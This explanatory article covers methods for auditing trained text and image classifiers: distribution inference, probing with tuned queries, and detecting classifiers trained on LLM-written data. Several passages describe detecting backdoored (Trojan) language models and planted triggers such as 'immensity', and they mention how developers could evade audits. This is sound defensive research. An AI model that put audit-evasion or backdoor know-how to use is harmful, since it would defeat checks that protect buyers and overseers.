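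1. The trainer picks $b$ from $\{0, 1\}$ at random.
2. The trainer draws a training set $S$ from $\mathcal{G}_b(\mathcal{D})$ and trains a model $M$ on it.
3. The auditor receives $M$.
4. The auditor guesses $\hat{b}$.

The auditor's advantage is

$$\text{Adv} = \big| \Pr[\hat{b} = 1 \mid b = 1] - \Pr[\hat{b} = 1 \mid b = 0] \big|,$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect audit. The definition requires the auditor to name both hypotheses in advance.

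Suri and Evans tried to ensure that an auditor could succeed only by telling the two distributions apart, not by recognising particular data. They gave the trainer and the auditor non-overlapping data, and kept training-set size and label balance equal under both hypotheses. On US census data, Ganju and colleagues had distinguished classifiers trained on 38% women from those trained on 65% women with 97% accuracy. Suri and Evans reproduced that figure with the original set-up, but accuracy fell to 62% with the stricter one. They conclude that the meta-classifier had been detecting other differences between the datasets. In another experiment, on computer-network graphs, a meta-classifier trained on only ten models was almost perfect when both parties drew on the same pool of data, but no better than guessing when they used separate pools.

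A simple black-box threshold test did just as well at telling 38% from 65%, with 63% accuracy. The auditor trains 50 models per distribution, measures their accuracy on a suitable test set, and chooses the accuracy level that best separates the two groups. The test needs only the labels that the target returns. The meta-classifier was clearly better at the more extreme contrast between no white people and 87%, with 99.9% accuracy against 92.4%.

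Raw accuracy is hard to compare across such questions, because some pairs of distributions are much more alike than others. Suri and Evans therefore asked how many records an auditor would have to draw directly from the training distribution to do equally well. If $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the two shares of, say, women, and the audit is right with probability $\omega$, the number is

$$n_{\text{leaked}} = \frac{\log\big(4\omega(1-\omega)\big)}{\log \max\left(\dfrac{\min(\alpha_0,\alpha_1)}{\max(\alpha_0,\alpha_1)},\; \dfrac{1-\max(\alpha_0,\alpha_1)}{1-\min(\alpha_0,\alpha_1)}\right)}.$$

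An accuracy of 95% corresponds to about 42 records if the shares are 50% and 52%, but only about three if they are 50% and 100%.

By this measure, most audits revealed very little. Even with the best attack, the median was 0.2 records for the share of women in an income classifier's training data and 0.3 for a smile detector. The exception among the image and census tasks was a classifier that estimated age from X-rays of hands, at 6.2 records. In the experiment, that classifier was a small network trained on features from a pre-trained one, so it is also the case most like a fine-tuned spam filter.

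Results improved when the meta-classifier estimated the share directly instead of choosing between two candidates. For the X-ray classifiers, the mean squared error was 0.001, or a typical error of about three percentage points. For the income classifiers, it was 0.053, or about 23 points. An auditor could use the X-ray estimates to say roughly how balanced a dataset was, but the income estimates are barely useful.

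### When outputs beat weights

Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, then built a black-box attack that usually beat the permutation-invariant meta-classifier. The auditor trains reference classifiers on both candidate distributions, sends the same ordinary records to all of them and to the target, and compares the output probabilities. The difference between a reference classifier $N$ and the target $M$ is their average Kullback–Leibler divergence,

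$$D(N \,\|\, M) = \mathbb{E}_{x} \sum_{c} N(x)_c \log \frac{N(x)_c}{M(x)_c},$$

where $N(x)_c$ is the probability that $N$ gives to class $c$. It is zero when the two always agree. The auditor then pairs reference classifiers from the two groups. In each pair, the one with the smaller divergence from the target wins a vote for its distribution.

The table gives the average accuracy in percent over a range of comparisons, most of them between a balanced training set and a skewed one. Random guessing would give 50%.

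| Target's task | Property of the training data | Black-box divergence attack | White-box meta-classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Share of women | 82.5 | 81.0 |
| Income | Share of white people | 83.7 | 75.4 |
| Surgical procedure | Share of women | 82.5 | 51.3 |
| Surgical procedure | Share of white people | 81.6 | 50.5 |
| Surgical procedure | Share of Hispanic people | 82.4 | 50.1 |
| Open mouth | Share with wavy hair | 62.1 | 86.1 |
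| Smile | Share of women | 85.3 | 68.4 |
| Gender | Share of young people | 86.3 | 81.2 |
| Open mouth | Share with high cheekbones | 76.7 | 88.6 |
| Bone age | Share of women | 94.5 | 95.2 |
| Sex from X-ray | Share below an age threshold | 99.8 | 75.2 |
| Subject of a paper | Average number of citation links | 92.6 | 71.9 |

The black-box attack outperformed the white-box method in nine of the twelve cases. On hospital records, the white-box method revealed almost nothing, while the black-box attack exceeded 80%.

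Despite these results, the weights provide at least as much information as queries do, because an auditor who has them can run the model and carry out the black-box attack too. Suri and colleagues attribute the results to the method. A meta-classifier for weights has to learn which patterns matter in a huge and complicated space, whereas the divergence attack compares behaviour directly and has nothing comparable to learn. Whether full access offers more than queries in principle is a separate mathematical question.

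Wavy hair is an exception. It has almost no correlation with an open mouth, so its share in the training set should barely affect the classifier's answers to ordinary photographs. Reading the weights still revealed that share 86% of the time. But reading the weights also beat querying for high cheekbones, which do correlate with an open mouth, so correlation can't be the whole explanation. Suri and colleagues also did not tune their queries, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

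The findings are encouraging for a buyer with only black-box access. The attack used 50 reference classifiers per distribution, but even five gave 73% accuracy on the share of women in the income classifiers' training data. When the target returned only labels, accuracy on that question fell from 82.5% to 77.3%. Knowing the developer's starting network helped. On the share of women in the X-ray data, average accuracy was 96.7% when the auditor and developer started from the same pre-trained network, and 91.2% when the developer trained from scratch instead. But a developer who knows which property an auditor will look for can hide its true share by re-sampling the data before training. Suri and colleagues found this simple defence far more effective than adding noise.

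### Networks as data

Machine-learning researchers outside privacy study the same problem under the name weight-space learning, which treats trained networks as data. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) compares three approaches. The first computes seven simple statistics for the weights and biases of each layer. These don't depend on neuron order, but they ignore how neurons relate to each other. The second turns the network into a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections, and trains a transformer on the graph. The third is probing, which combines tuned queries with a meta-classifier, as kennen-io does. Neuron order doesn't affect probing because permuting hidden neurons leaves the outputs unchanged.

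The experiments used two types of benchmark. In the first, each network stores a single image by mapping the coordinates of a point to its brightness, and the task is to identify the digit or item of clothing in the image. In the second, the networks are small image classifiers, and the task is to rank them by accuracy. The score for ranking is Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one.

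| Method | Probes | Digits | Clothing | Ranking, first collection | Ranking, second collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0 | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Graph network | 0 | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Graph network | 128 | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Plain probing | 64 | 87.3% | 78.4% | 0.933 | 0.885 |
| Plain probing | 128 | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
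| Probe generator | 128 | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

With 128 probes, plain probing matched or beat the graph network that used only weights. When the graph network also used probe outputs, it matched or beat plain probing on most tasks but still did worse on clothing.

The tuned probes were not especially good, however. Random inputs did about as well, and on clothing they did better, with 85.6% against 80.8% for 128 probes. This conflicts with the digit classifiers of Oh and colleagues, where tuning clearly helped. Kahana and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the probes had picked up peculiarities of the training networks. Their remedy is to stop tuning each probe independently. Each probe becomes

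$$p_i = G(z_i),$$

where $z_i$ is a short vector of its own and $G$ is a generator that all the probes share. Training adjusts both. The generator is a stack of linear layers with no non-linear functions between them. Such a stack can express no more than a single linear map, but gradient descent tends to find simpler solutions when it trains the stack. For images, the layers are convolutional, which encourages probes with local structure. Adding the usual non-linear functions made the overfitting worse.

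Probe generators also needed less computation than graph networks, by a factor of about 28 on one set of image classifiers and about 3,000 on the digit networks.

Both benchmarks favour probing. If a network stores a picture of a seven, querying it at enough points reproduces the picture. Accuracy is also visible in the outputs because better classifiers tend to be more confident, and a predictor that used only how spread out the probabilities were reached a $\tau$ of 0.877. The origin of a training set may be harder to detect from outputs, and Kahana and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test text, where they expect a generator to need some prior knowledge of language. Their method requires every network to have the same classes in the same order, and the computing resources it needs would be a serious obstacle for large models.

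### Why flattened weights probably failed on text classifiers

Unlike most of the networks above, the classifiers that Wu and colleagues audited are fine-tuned from pre-trained models. If a developer and an auditor both start from the same copy of BERT, the 300th neuron in a given layer is the same neuron in both, with the same initial weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights comparatively little and is unlikely to swap the neuron with another. The layers that a developer adds for the task start from random values, but they contain only a small share of the parameters. The order of neurons is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the near-random results.

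Evidence from backdoor detection supports the same conclusion. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) sorted the weights before classifying them. Sorting greatly improved detection for models trained from scratch, where their detector otherwise did little better than guessing, but made results slightly worse for fine-tuned models. They suggest that models with a common origin represent concepts in similar ways, so sorting destroys useful information about position.

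A likelier cause is the number of parameters. DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, has about 66 million, and an auditor who has to fine-tune every reference classifier may have only about a hundred of them. If the vectors $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ are linearly independent, which is to be expected when there are so many more parameters than classifiers, then for any labels $y_1, \dots, y_k$ there is a vector $u$ with

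$$u \cdot \theta_i = y_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

A linear meta-classifier can fit all hundred reference classifiers perfectly even if the auditor assigned their labels by coin toss, so a perfect fit is not evidence of how well the meta-classifier will do on the target.

Looking at one weight at a time does not remove the difficulty. Suppose the auditor has 50 synthetic and 50 real classifiers and checks how well each weight separates them. For a weight that has nothing to do with the data's origin, the AUC is 50% on average, with a standard deviation of

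$$\sqrt{\frac{50 + 50 + 1}{12 \cdot 50 \cdot 50}} \approx 0.058,$$

or about six percentage points. Around one irrelevant weight in 1,800 would then score above 70% or below 30% by luck. Among 66 million, that makes more than 35,000 weights that look informative and aren't. Differences in training length would add more variation, since longer fine-tuning can move the weights further from their starting point.

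This explanation is an inference, not something that Wu and colleagues tested. Their result also concerns only a meta-classifier trained on the flattened vector, and stronger ways of reading weights exist. Huster and colleagues start from the same flattened parameters but prepare them carefully:

1. They subtract the weights of the shared pre-trained model, which leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning.
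2. They rescale each tensor (a block of parameters, such as one layer's weight matrix) by its standard deviation.
3. They train a small classifier on each tensor, test it on held-out models, and keep the 25 tensors that generalise best.
4. From those they keep the 1,000 individual weights that best separate the two groups, and fit a regularised linear classifier to them.

Huster and colleagues report that this recipe works very well on many backdoor benchmarks, including text models, with as few as 40 training models per architecture in some rounds. It can therefore work even when there are far more parameters than examples. Their success doesn't show that the recipe would detect synthetic data, because a backdoor may leave a more concentrated mark on the weights than a different source of training emails does. The failure of flattened weights doesn't rule this out either, and comparing the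 two methods would take little extra work for anyone who has already trained the reference classifiers.

Tuned queries reduce the problem by giving the meta-classifier far fewer inputs. Ten queries to a spam filter return 20 probabilities, only ten of which are independent because each pair adds up to one. The queries themselves can still overfit, as Kahana and colleagues found with images. A single tuned query of 20 embedding vectors for BERT has 15,360 adjustable numbers, far fewer than 66 million but still too many to determine from a hundred reference classifiers.

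## How are continuous inputs optimised for a text classifier?

A tuned text query consists of embedding vectors because small steps along a gradient don't lead from one word to another. BERT's embedding table holds only about 30,000 of the $2^{24{,}576}$ vectors that 768 32-bit numbers can represent, so a step almost never ends on another token's vector.

In *PICCOLO*, a study of backdoor detection in text classifiers, Liu, Shen and colleagues attribute the difficulty of optimising text with gradients to the token lookup. Every later operation is differentiable, so an auditor can compute gradients from the output probabilities back to the embeddings. The gradients stop there because the model looks up each token by its number in the vocabulary, and these numbers are only labels. In BERT's vocabulary, for example, 2,126 stands for "way", and there is no token 2,126.01.

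Wu and colleagues, who built their classifiers on BERT and DistilBERT, therefore skip the lookup and tune the vectors directly, as Xu and colleagues did when searching for Trojans.

### The audit step by step

Wu and colleagues call their method tuning-based auditing. For the spam filter, it works as follows:

1. The auditor trains 100 reference classifiers from the same pre-trained model as the target. Half of them learn only from human-written emails, and the other half learn from sets that include synthetic emails. She then freezes all their parameters.
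2. She creates five queries, each a sequence of embedding vectors, and gives them starting values, such as random numbers.
3. She feeds the queries into every reference classifier, just after the token lookup, and collects the output probabilities.
4. She passes each classifier's probabilities to the meta-classifier, which estimates how likely that classifier is to be synthetic.
5. She compares the estimates with the known labels, computes the gradient of the error, and slightly adjusts both the queries and the meta-classifier.
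6. She repeats steps 3 to 5 until she has gone through the reference classifiers 50 times.

In symbols, the reference classifiers $C_1, \dots, C_k$ again have labels $y_1, \dots, y_k$, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ are their frozen parameters. The queries are $q_1, \dots, q_n$, with $n = 5$, and $\phi$ stands for all the numbers in them. $C_{\theta_i}(q_j)$ is the list of probabilities that classifier $i$ returns for query $j$. The meta-classifier has parameters $\omega$, and $P_\omega(y_i \mid \dots)$ is the probability it gives to the correct label. The auditor solves

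$$\max_{\phi,\,\omega} \; \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log P_\omega\big(y_i \mid C_{\theta_i}(q_1), \dots, C_{\theta_i}(q_n)\big).$$

This is the kennen-io objective with one yes-or-no attribute and embedding vectors instead of images. The parameters $\theta_i$ affect the result but don't appear under the "max" because they are fixed.

The meta-classifier is a three-layer network with 32 neurons in its hidden layer. For a spam filter, it receives ten numbers, two for each query, and has only a few hundred parameters. The queries contain far more adjustable numbers, so they make up most of what the auditor fits to the reference classifiers.

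To test the firm's filter, the auditor freezes the queries and the meta-classifier too. She runs the five queries through the filter once and passes the ten resulting probabilities to the meta-classifier, which then classifies the filter.

Wu and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 queries on spam filters and found little benefit in using more than five. The number of reference classifiers mattered more. Twenty were enough when every synthetic classifier was trained only on LLM text, but 100 worked better when the share of synthetic text varied from 10% to 100%. Training one spam filter took about 69 seconds, so a set of 100 took just under two hours and cost $7.20 on a rented GPU.

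It is a little surprising that the method works on BERT. Liu and colleagues found it hard to train a good meta-classifier of this kind for large transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT, and they report that a few other teams in the TrojAI programme did too. But those teams were looking for backdoors, and synthetic training data probably changes a classifier's outputs on a much wider range of inputs than a backdoor does.

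### A toy example

A made-up example with two numbers per vector shows what an auditor gains by leaving the vocabulary. Each classifier in it has two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$, reads a single vector $x$, and returns the spam probability

$$\sigma(w \cdot x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2)}}.$$

Training on human-written emails gives $w = (1, 0.2)$, and training on synthetic emails gives $w = (1, 0.8)$. The vocabulary has only two words, with embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. The "signal" in the table is the difference in $w \cdot x$ between the two classifiers, and the "noise" is how far $w \cdot x$ moves when the first weight changes by 0.3.

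| Query | Real classifier's output | Synthetic classifier's output | Signal | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Word (1, 1) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Free vector (−5, 10) | 0.05 | 0.95 | 6 | 1.5 |

The first word does not separate the classifiers at all, and the second separates them by only 0.09, while the free vector separates them almost completely. The vector's second number, 10, magnifies the difference between the weights 0.2 and 0.8. Its first number, −5, cancels enough of what the classifiers have in common to put their outputs on opposite sides of 0.5.

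In practice, two filters trained on the same kind of data end up with somewhat different weights, because the order of the examples and the starting values of the output layer vary. Suppose the first weight can be up to 0.3 above or below 1. The free vector amplifies this noise to 1.5, five times as much as either word does, but it amplifies the signal tenfold, from 0.6 to 6. With the word $(1, 1)$, a real classifier whose first weight is 1.3 and a synthetic one whose first weight is 0.7 both return 0.82, so the auditor can't tell them apart. With the free vector, every real classifier returns at most 0.18 and every synthetic one at least 0.82.

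The better ratio comes from the vector's direction, so making the vector longer would not improve it further. The vector $(-10, 20)$ doubles both the signal and the noise, so their ratio stays at four. Length would probably matter even less in BERT, which rescales its input vectors to a standard size before the first layer.

In this example, an auditor can also find $w_2$ without free vectors, by sending both words, converting the two outputs back into values of $w \cdot x$, and subtracting one from the other. The result is exact whatever the first weight is. This works only because the toy classifier is linear. BERT is not linear, so an auditor generally can't work out its response to a free vector by combining its responses to ordinary emails.

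### What access the audit requires

Wu and colleagues present tuning-based auditing as a white-box method, but it needs only grey-box access through an interface that accepts embedding vectors and returns probabilities. A firm might offer a prospective buyer such an interface, with the filter kept on its own server, more readily than it would hand over a copy. The buyer would then have to trust the firm to run the queries on the filter it actually sells. Ordinary customers don't send embedding vectors, so a dishonest firm could easily recognise these queries and route them to a different model.

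The auditor needs to know which pre-trained model the target was built on, because an embedding vector is meaningful only in the network whose later layers were trained to process it. A different base model may use vectors of a different length, in which case the queries won't run, or vectors of the same length whose entries have different meanings.

In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) make this point about soft prompts, which are tuned vectors that steer a generative model. Their experiments suggest that these vectors can fail even between closely related models. They tuned prompts to match a picture according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, then gave the prompts to the image generator Stable Diffusion, which used the same text encoder. Across four collections of pictures, the new images resembled the originals less when the prompts were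 eight free vectors (similarity scores of 0.41 to 0.55) than when they were eight real tokens (0.60 to 0.71). The result shows how closely free vectors can fit the model they were tuned on, although an audit is an easier case because the reference classifiers and the target all perform the same task.

An auditor who has a copy of the filter can identify its base model from the architecture, or by comparing its embedding table with those of public models. If she has only an interface that accepts vectors, the firm has to tell her what the base model is. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the auditor uses the wrong LLM or a different collection of human-written reviews, but the reference classifiers and targets in those tests still had the same base model.

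It also matters how much of the base model the developer trained. Wu and colleagues probably trained the whole network, although they write that they tuned a linear classification layer on top of the pre-trained models, which could mean that they froze everything else. The instructions they released with their code don't mention freezing any layers. Their learning rate, 0.00002, is typical for training all of BERT and would be unusually low for a new output layer alone.

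If they did freeze the rest, the results would be much less impressive. All the classifiers would turn an input $x$ into the same internal vector $h(x)$, and a spam filter's probability $p$ would follow

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = a \cdot h(x) + b,$$

where only the 768 numbers in $a$ and the single number $b$ differ between classifiers. This is the toy example again, with $h(x)$ in place of $x$. An auditor who knew the base model could send 769 suitable emails through the ordinary interface and, if the filter returned its probabilities precisely enough, solve for $a$ and $b$. She would then know everything the developer had changed, without feeding in a single free vector.

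Anyone repeating the experiments should also check the settings. The released commands for the tuning-based audit list 200 queries, 20 reference classifiers and 30 epochs, whereas the paper uses five queries, 100 reference classifiers and 50 epochs.

### Turning vectors back into words

A buyer with only black-box access could tune vectors on her own reference classifiers, replace each vector with the nearest token and send the result as an email, but the replacement can greatly shrink the gap between classifiers. In the toy example, the word nearest to $(-5, 10)$ has the embedding $(1, 1)$, so the replacement reduces the gap between the two classifiers from 0.9 to 0.09.

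Liu and colleagues describe a TrojAI classifier with the planted trigger "immensity". They optimised an embedding vector that changed the classifier's answer on all 20 sample sentences. The word nearest to this vector was "lankan", which is unrelated to the trigger and changed the answer on only a quarter of the sentences.

A better approach is to take the vocabulary into account during optimisation. The simplest way is to replace the vector with the nearest token after every step, but the search can then get stuck. In the toy example, suppose the auditor starts from $(1, 0)$ with a step size of 0.5. The first step takes her to about $(1, 0.06)$. The nearest word is still $(1, 0)$, so the replacement undoes this step and every later one.

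Wen and colleagues avoid this by keeping two versions of the query. $P$ is a free vector, and $P'$ is the token nearest to it. Each step computes the gradient at the real token but applies it to the free vector:

$$P' = \text{Proj}(P), \qquad P \leftarrow P - \gamma\, \nabla_{P'} \mathcal{L}(P'),$$

where $\text{Proj}$ finds the nearest token, $\gamma$ is the step size and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. Small steps can now add up. If $P$ starts at $(1, 0.4)$, its nearest word is $(1, 0)$. Each step raises the second number by about 0.06, and after two steps $P$ is closer to $(1, 1)$, so the query switches to the better word. Wen and colleagues report that prompts found in this way did better on text classification than those from other methods of optimising text.

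An older technique, AutoPrompt, uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then tests them. Wen and colleagues note that this quickly comes to require a lot of computation. An auditor would need even more, because she would have to test every candidate on all her reference classifiers. Trying 100 candidates at one position in a query would take 10,000 runs.

Other researchers allow mixtures of words during the search. The embedding becomes a weighted average,

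$$e = \sum_{v} t_v E_v, \qquad t_v \ge 0, \quad \sum_v t_v = 1,$$

where $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$ and $t_v$ is its weight. The weights can change smoothly, so gradients work again, but the search has to end on a single token. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, control this with a temperature, a setting that determines how evenly the weights are spread. A high temperature permits broad mixtures, and as the temperature falls the weight concentrates on one token. Starting with a low temperature would make the optimisation difficult, which is why Shen and colleagues lower it gradually.

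Restricting the search to mixtures makes it easier to convert the result back to words, but removes most of the freedom that made the vectors useful. In the toy example, the mixtures of the two words are the points $(1, s)$ with $s$ between 0 and 1. The best of these is the word $(1, 1)$ itself, and $(-5, 10)$ is far outside this set.

Liu and colleagues also optimise weights over the vocabulary, but their method doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. It collects the words that receive the most weight and tests whether the classifier reacts unusually strongly to any of them. Across 3,839 clean and tampered text models, this gave an AUC of around 90% for every type of attack, while a rival method that looked for working triggers reached 70%. Approximating the trigger in words is apparently enough to detect a backdoor.

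To audit a synthetic spam filter, an auditor would need a few strings of tokens to which synthetic and real filters respond differently. She has no exact phrase to recover, because nobody planted a trigger word in the filter. She could use the method of Wen and colleagues to search for these strings on her reference classifiers, then feed the outputs to the same meta-classifier. Wu and colleagues did not try this, and their black-box audits use ordinary emails written by people or by an LLM. The experiment would need no new reference classifiers. Unlike vectors, text queries can also run on a target with a different embedding space, and Wen and colleagues found that their text prompts transferred well between networks.

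One practical problem is that an email interface re-tokenises the text. Optimised prompts tend to mix real words with gibberish, which may be split into different tokens from the ones the auditor chose. A larger problem is that the most informative differences between synthetic and real filters may lie in directions that no sequence of words can reach, as in the toy example.

### Why tuned vectors are hard to interpret

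An auditor who can submit vectors directly may still want to know what they mean. *Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) gives good reason not to infer a tuned query's meaning from the tokens nearest to it. If those tokens were "Dear valued customer", for example, it would not follow that synthetic filters react strongly to that kind of greeting.

They studied continuous prompts, vectors placed in front of an input so that a language model performs a task, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. They then tried to make the prompt resemble a text of their choice. If $p$ is the prompt, $L$ its length and $E(\text{text})$ the embeddings of the chosen text, they minimised

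$$\ell(p) + \gamma\, \frac{\lVert p - E(\text{text}) \rVert^2}{L},$$

where $\ell(p)$ measures the errors on the task and $\gamma$, usually 0.01, sets how strongly the text attracts the prompt. They used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with five classification tasks and 62 texts. The texts were instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large collection.

The prompts' nearest tokens nearly always matched the chosen text, and the prompts still performed well. On film reviews, average accuracy fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the nearest tokens matched the chosen text almost word for word. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another rated film reviews, although its nearest tokens were a line of program code. The average loss of accuracy was about 1.5%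 both for prompts near a correct description of the task and for prompts near irrelevant text.

Khashabi and colleagues explain this with geometry. Each token is the nearest one to infinitely many vectors, which fill a region of the space. A deep network can respond very differently to two vectors in the same region, because many layers of computation follow. Larger versions of GPT-2 gave the researchers even more freedom, with an accuracy loss of 1.2% for the smallest version and 0.2% for the largest. Very short prompts gave them less, and with only four tokens they could not get the nearest tokens to match the chosen text well without hurting accuracy.

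These misleading prompts came from a deliberate search, so the study doesn't show that the tokens nearest to an ordinary tuned query are always meaningless. They could occasionally be informative, but an auditor can't tell when. A different random starting point might also produce other vectors that work equally well but have different nearest tokens.

This limits how she can defend her verdict if the firm disputes it. She can't point to a sentence and explain why only a filter trained on LLM text would respond to it as theirs did. She can train new reference classifiers, run the same queries on them, and report how often the verdict is correct. That is evidence that the test works, but it doesn't explain why the firm's filter failed it. An audit that sends ordinary text is easier to explain, because anyone can read the emails and see how confident the filter was about each one.

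### Why the method stops at classifiers

Wu and colleagues also audit text summarisers, but only with ordinary articles. They compare a model's summaries with ones written by people, and a model trained on synthetic summaries tends to score lower. They give two reasons for not tuning the queries.

The first problem is that this comparison needs a correct summary for every input, and a sequence of free vectors has none. The second affects measures that don't need a correct summary, such as perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Early in tuning, the query is still nonsense and the summarisers output only placeholder tokens, so the meta-classifier has almost nothing to learn from and its training converges with difficulty.

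Both problems arise from judging the text that a summariser produces. An auditor with enough access could instead read the probabilities that the summariser assigns to each possible next token, much as she reads a classifier's output probabilities. These probabilities change smoothly with the query even when the text is useless. But BART, which Wu and colleagues used for summaries, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so five queries would give the meta-classifier about 250,000 numbers per summariser instead of ten. With only a hundred reference models, the meta-classifier could easily overfit, as one trained on flattened weights can.

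## What trace does synthetic training data leave, and which queries find it?

Tuned vectors are harder to submit and explain than ordinary emails, so an auditor would want to know how much accuracy they add. The main evidence is an experiment that Wu and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2025. They audited the same classifiers with tuned queries, LLM-written texts and human-written texts.

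### How the researchers made the classifiers

They started from three public collections of human-written text and had LLMs produce a synthetic counterpart to each.

| Task | Collection | Classes | Training texts per classifier | Source of the synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | IMDB | positive, negative | 3,000 | an LLM writes a review from a film's title and outline |
| News topics | AG News | world, sports, business, science and technology | 8,000 | an LLM paraphrases a real article |
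| Spam | Enron-Spam | spam, legitimate | 4,000 | an LLM paraphrases a real email |

Every classifier was trained on equal numbers of texts from each class, and those trained on synthetic texts were given as many as those trained on real ones. Target and reference classifiers were both trained for five epochs on reviews and three on news and emails.

The synthetic text came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 and from two smaller LLMs with public parameters, Mistral 7B and ChatGLM3. All four date from 2023, so the experiment can't show whether newer LLMs leave an equally strong trace.

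For the film reviews, Wu and colleagues used zero-shot prompting, in which the LLM writes from a description without seeing an example. It wrote one positive and one negative review for each film. Zero-shot prompting produced poor news articles and emails, so for those they gave the LLM a human-written text with its label and asked it to paraphrase the text. They also raised the temperature (the randomness of the LLM's word choice) for the paraphrases to make them differ more from the originals.

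To imitate an auditor who can't see the developer's files, the experiment used separate human-written texts and differently worded prompts for the auditor and the developer. The prompts still have a lot in common. Both spam prompts ask for a creative, informal email and describe how scammers disguise spam as everyday chat or as something formal and serious. A real developer's prompts might be much less like the auditor's.

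The base models were DistilBERT and BERT. For each of them, the researchers tested three kinds of synthetic classifier:

- all-synthetic classifiers, with training text entirely from one LLM;
- single-LLM mixtures, in which the share of text from one LLM ranges from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points and people wrote the rest;
- four-LLM mixtures, which combine human-written text with text from all four LLMs in random proportions.

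Each test had 50 real and 50 synthetic targets, so guessing would be right half the time. Tests on single-LLM mixtures had five targets at each of the ten shares. Each result is the average of five runs with different random seeds.

Most classifiers trained on synthetic text were not obviously bad at their job, so a buyer usually couldn't identify them by testing them on real data, which makes an audit more useful. DistilBERT news classifiers labelled 91.7% of real articles correctly when people had written all the training text, and 89.1% when GPT-3.5 had. Film review classifiers were an exception. Their accuracy on real reviews was nearly 90% when trained only on real text and close to that for most mixtures of real and synthetic text, but it fell to about 80% when an LLM had written all the training text.

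### Why LLM-written training data might make a classifier more confident

Earlier research found that LLM-written text differs from human text in vocabulary, structure and meaning. Wu and colleagues suppose that a classifier trained on LLM-written text learns to use these peculiarities to predict the label. It should then be more confident about new LLM-written texts, which share the peculiarities, than about human-written ones.

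They also suggest that the peculiarities would help to predict the label because an LLM receives the label before it writes. A person who half liked a film may write a lukewarm review, but an LLM told to write a positive review will probably write an unmistakably positive one. The boundary between classes would then be clearer in synthetic data than in human data.

As a made-up example, suppose a filter's spam probability is $\sigma(a t + b s)$, with $\sigma$ defined as in the earlier toy example. Here $t$ measures how spam-like an email's content is, and $s$ measures wording habits the LLM has when it writes spam ($s = 1$) or legitimate mail ($s = -1$). Emails written by people have none of these habits, so $s = 0$. The filters differ in their weights $a$ and $b$.

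| Filter | $a$ | $b$ | Output for LLM-written spam ($t = 1$, $s = 1$) | Output for human-written spam ($t = 1$, $s = 0$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| All-synthetic | 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Mixture | 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The habits don't appear in the real filter's training data, and that filter gives them no weight. The all-synthetic filter uses them and gives less weight to the content, so it is more confident on LLM-written spam and less confident on human-written spam. The mixture filter has to classify human-written emails by their content, but it can still use the habits when they are present.

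The LLM's habits help the filter only because they differ between the classes. If an LLM wrote spam and legitimate mail in the same polished style, that style would not help a filter separate them, and training would do little to make the filter respond to it. This kind of audit therefore detects differences in how the LLM writes each class, not LLM style in general.

Some evidence for clearer boundaries in the data itself comes from t-SNE plots, which are two-dimensional maps that place similar texts close together. On maps of 1,000 texts each, the classes became easier to tell apart by eye as the share of LLM-written text rose. An image classifier trained to recognise maps that included synthetic text was right 99.0% of the time for film reviews and 94.2% for news. On the news maps, the paraphrases were scattered among the real articles, so the image classifier could not have relied on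 a separate cluster of LLM text. But it may have used some feature of the maps other than the boundary between classes.

The similarity of LLM texts to one another could also raise confidence. *Human Texts Are Outliers* (2025), a study of how to detect LLM-written text, measured the distances between texts' vector representations in a model. In one collection, the average cosine distance was 0.30 between LLM texts and 0.47 between human texts. If LLM texts are this similar, a classifier trained on them has already seen texts much like any new one from the same LLM. It might be confident about the new text even if the boundary between the classes were no clearer than in human data.

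The spam prompts give another reason for doubt. They called for spam that looks like ordinary conversation, and for legitimate emails that look like spam because they touch on sensitive topics. If the LLM complied, the boundary should have become less clear, yet the audits worked about as well on spam filters as on the other classifiers. The LLM's spam may have remained easy to recognise, but the maps cover only reviews and news, so they can't show whether it did.

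One could test the explanation by having an LLM write emails without specifying a label and asking people to label them afterwards. The extra confidence should shrink if it comes from writing to fit a label, but remain if it comes from the similarity of LLM texts. Wu and colleagues did not try this, but their audits only require that classifiers trained on synthetic data differ reliably from those trained on real data, whatever the cause.

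### Auditing with ordinary text

The simplest test follows directly from the hypothesis and needs only black-box access. The auditor has an LLM write $n$ texts with known labels, which she gets for free because she specified them in the prompt. She sends the texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to the target $C$ and averages the probabilities that it gives to the correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$. She calls the target synthetic if

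$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} C(x_i)_{y_i} > \tau.$$

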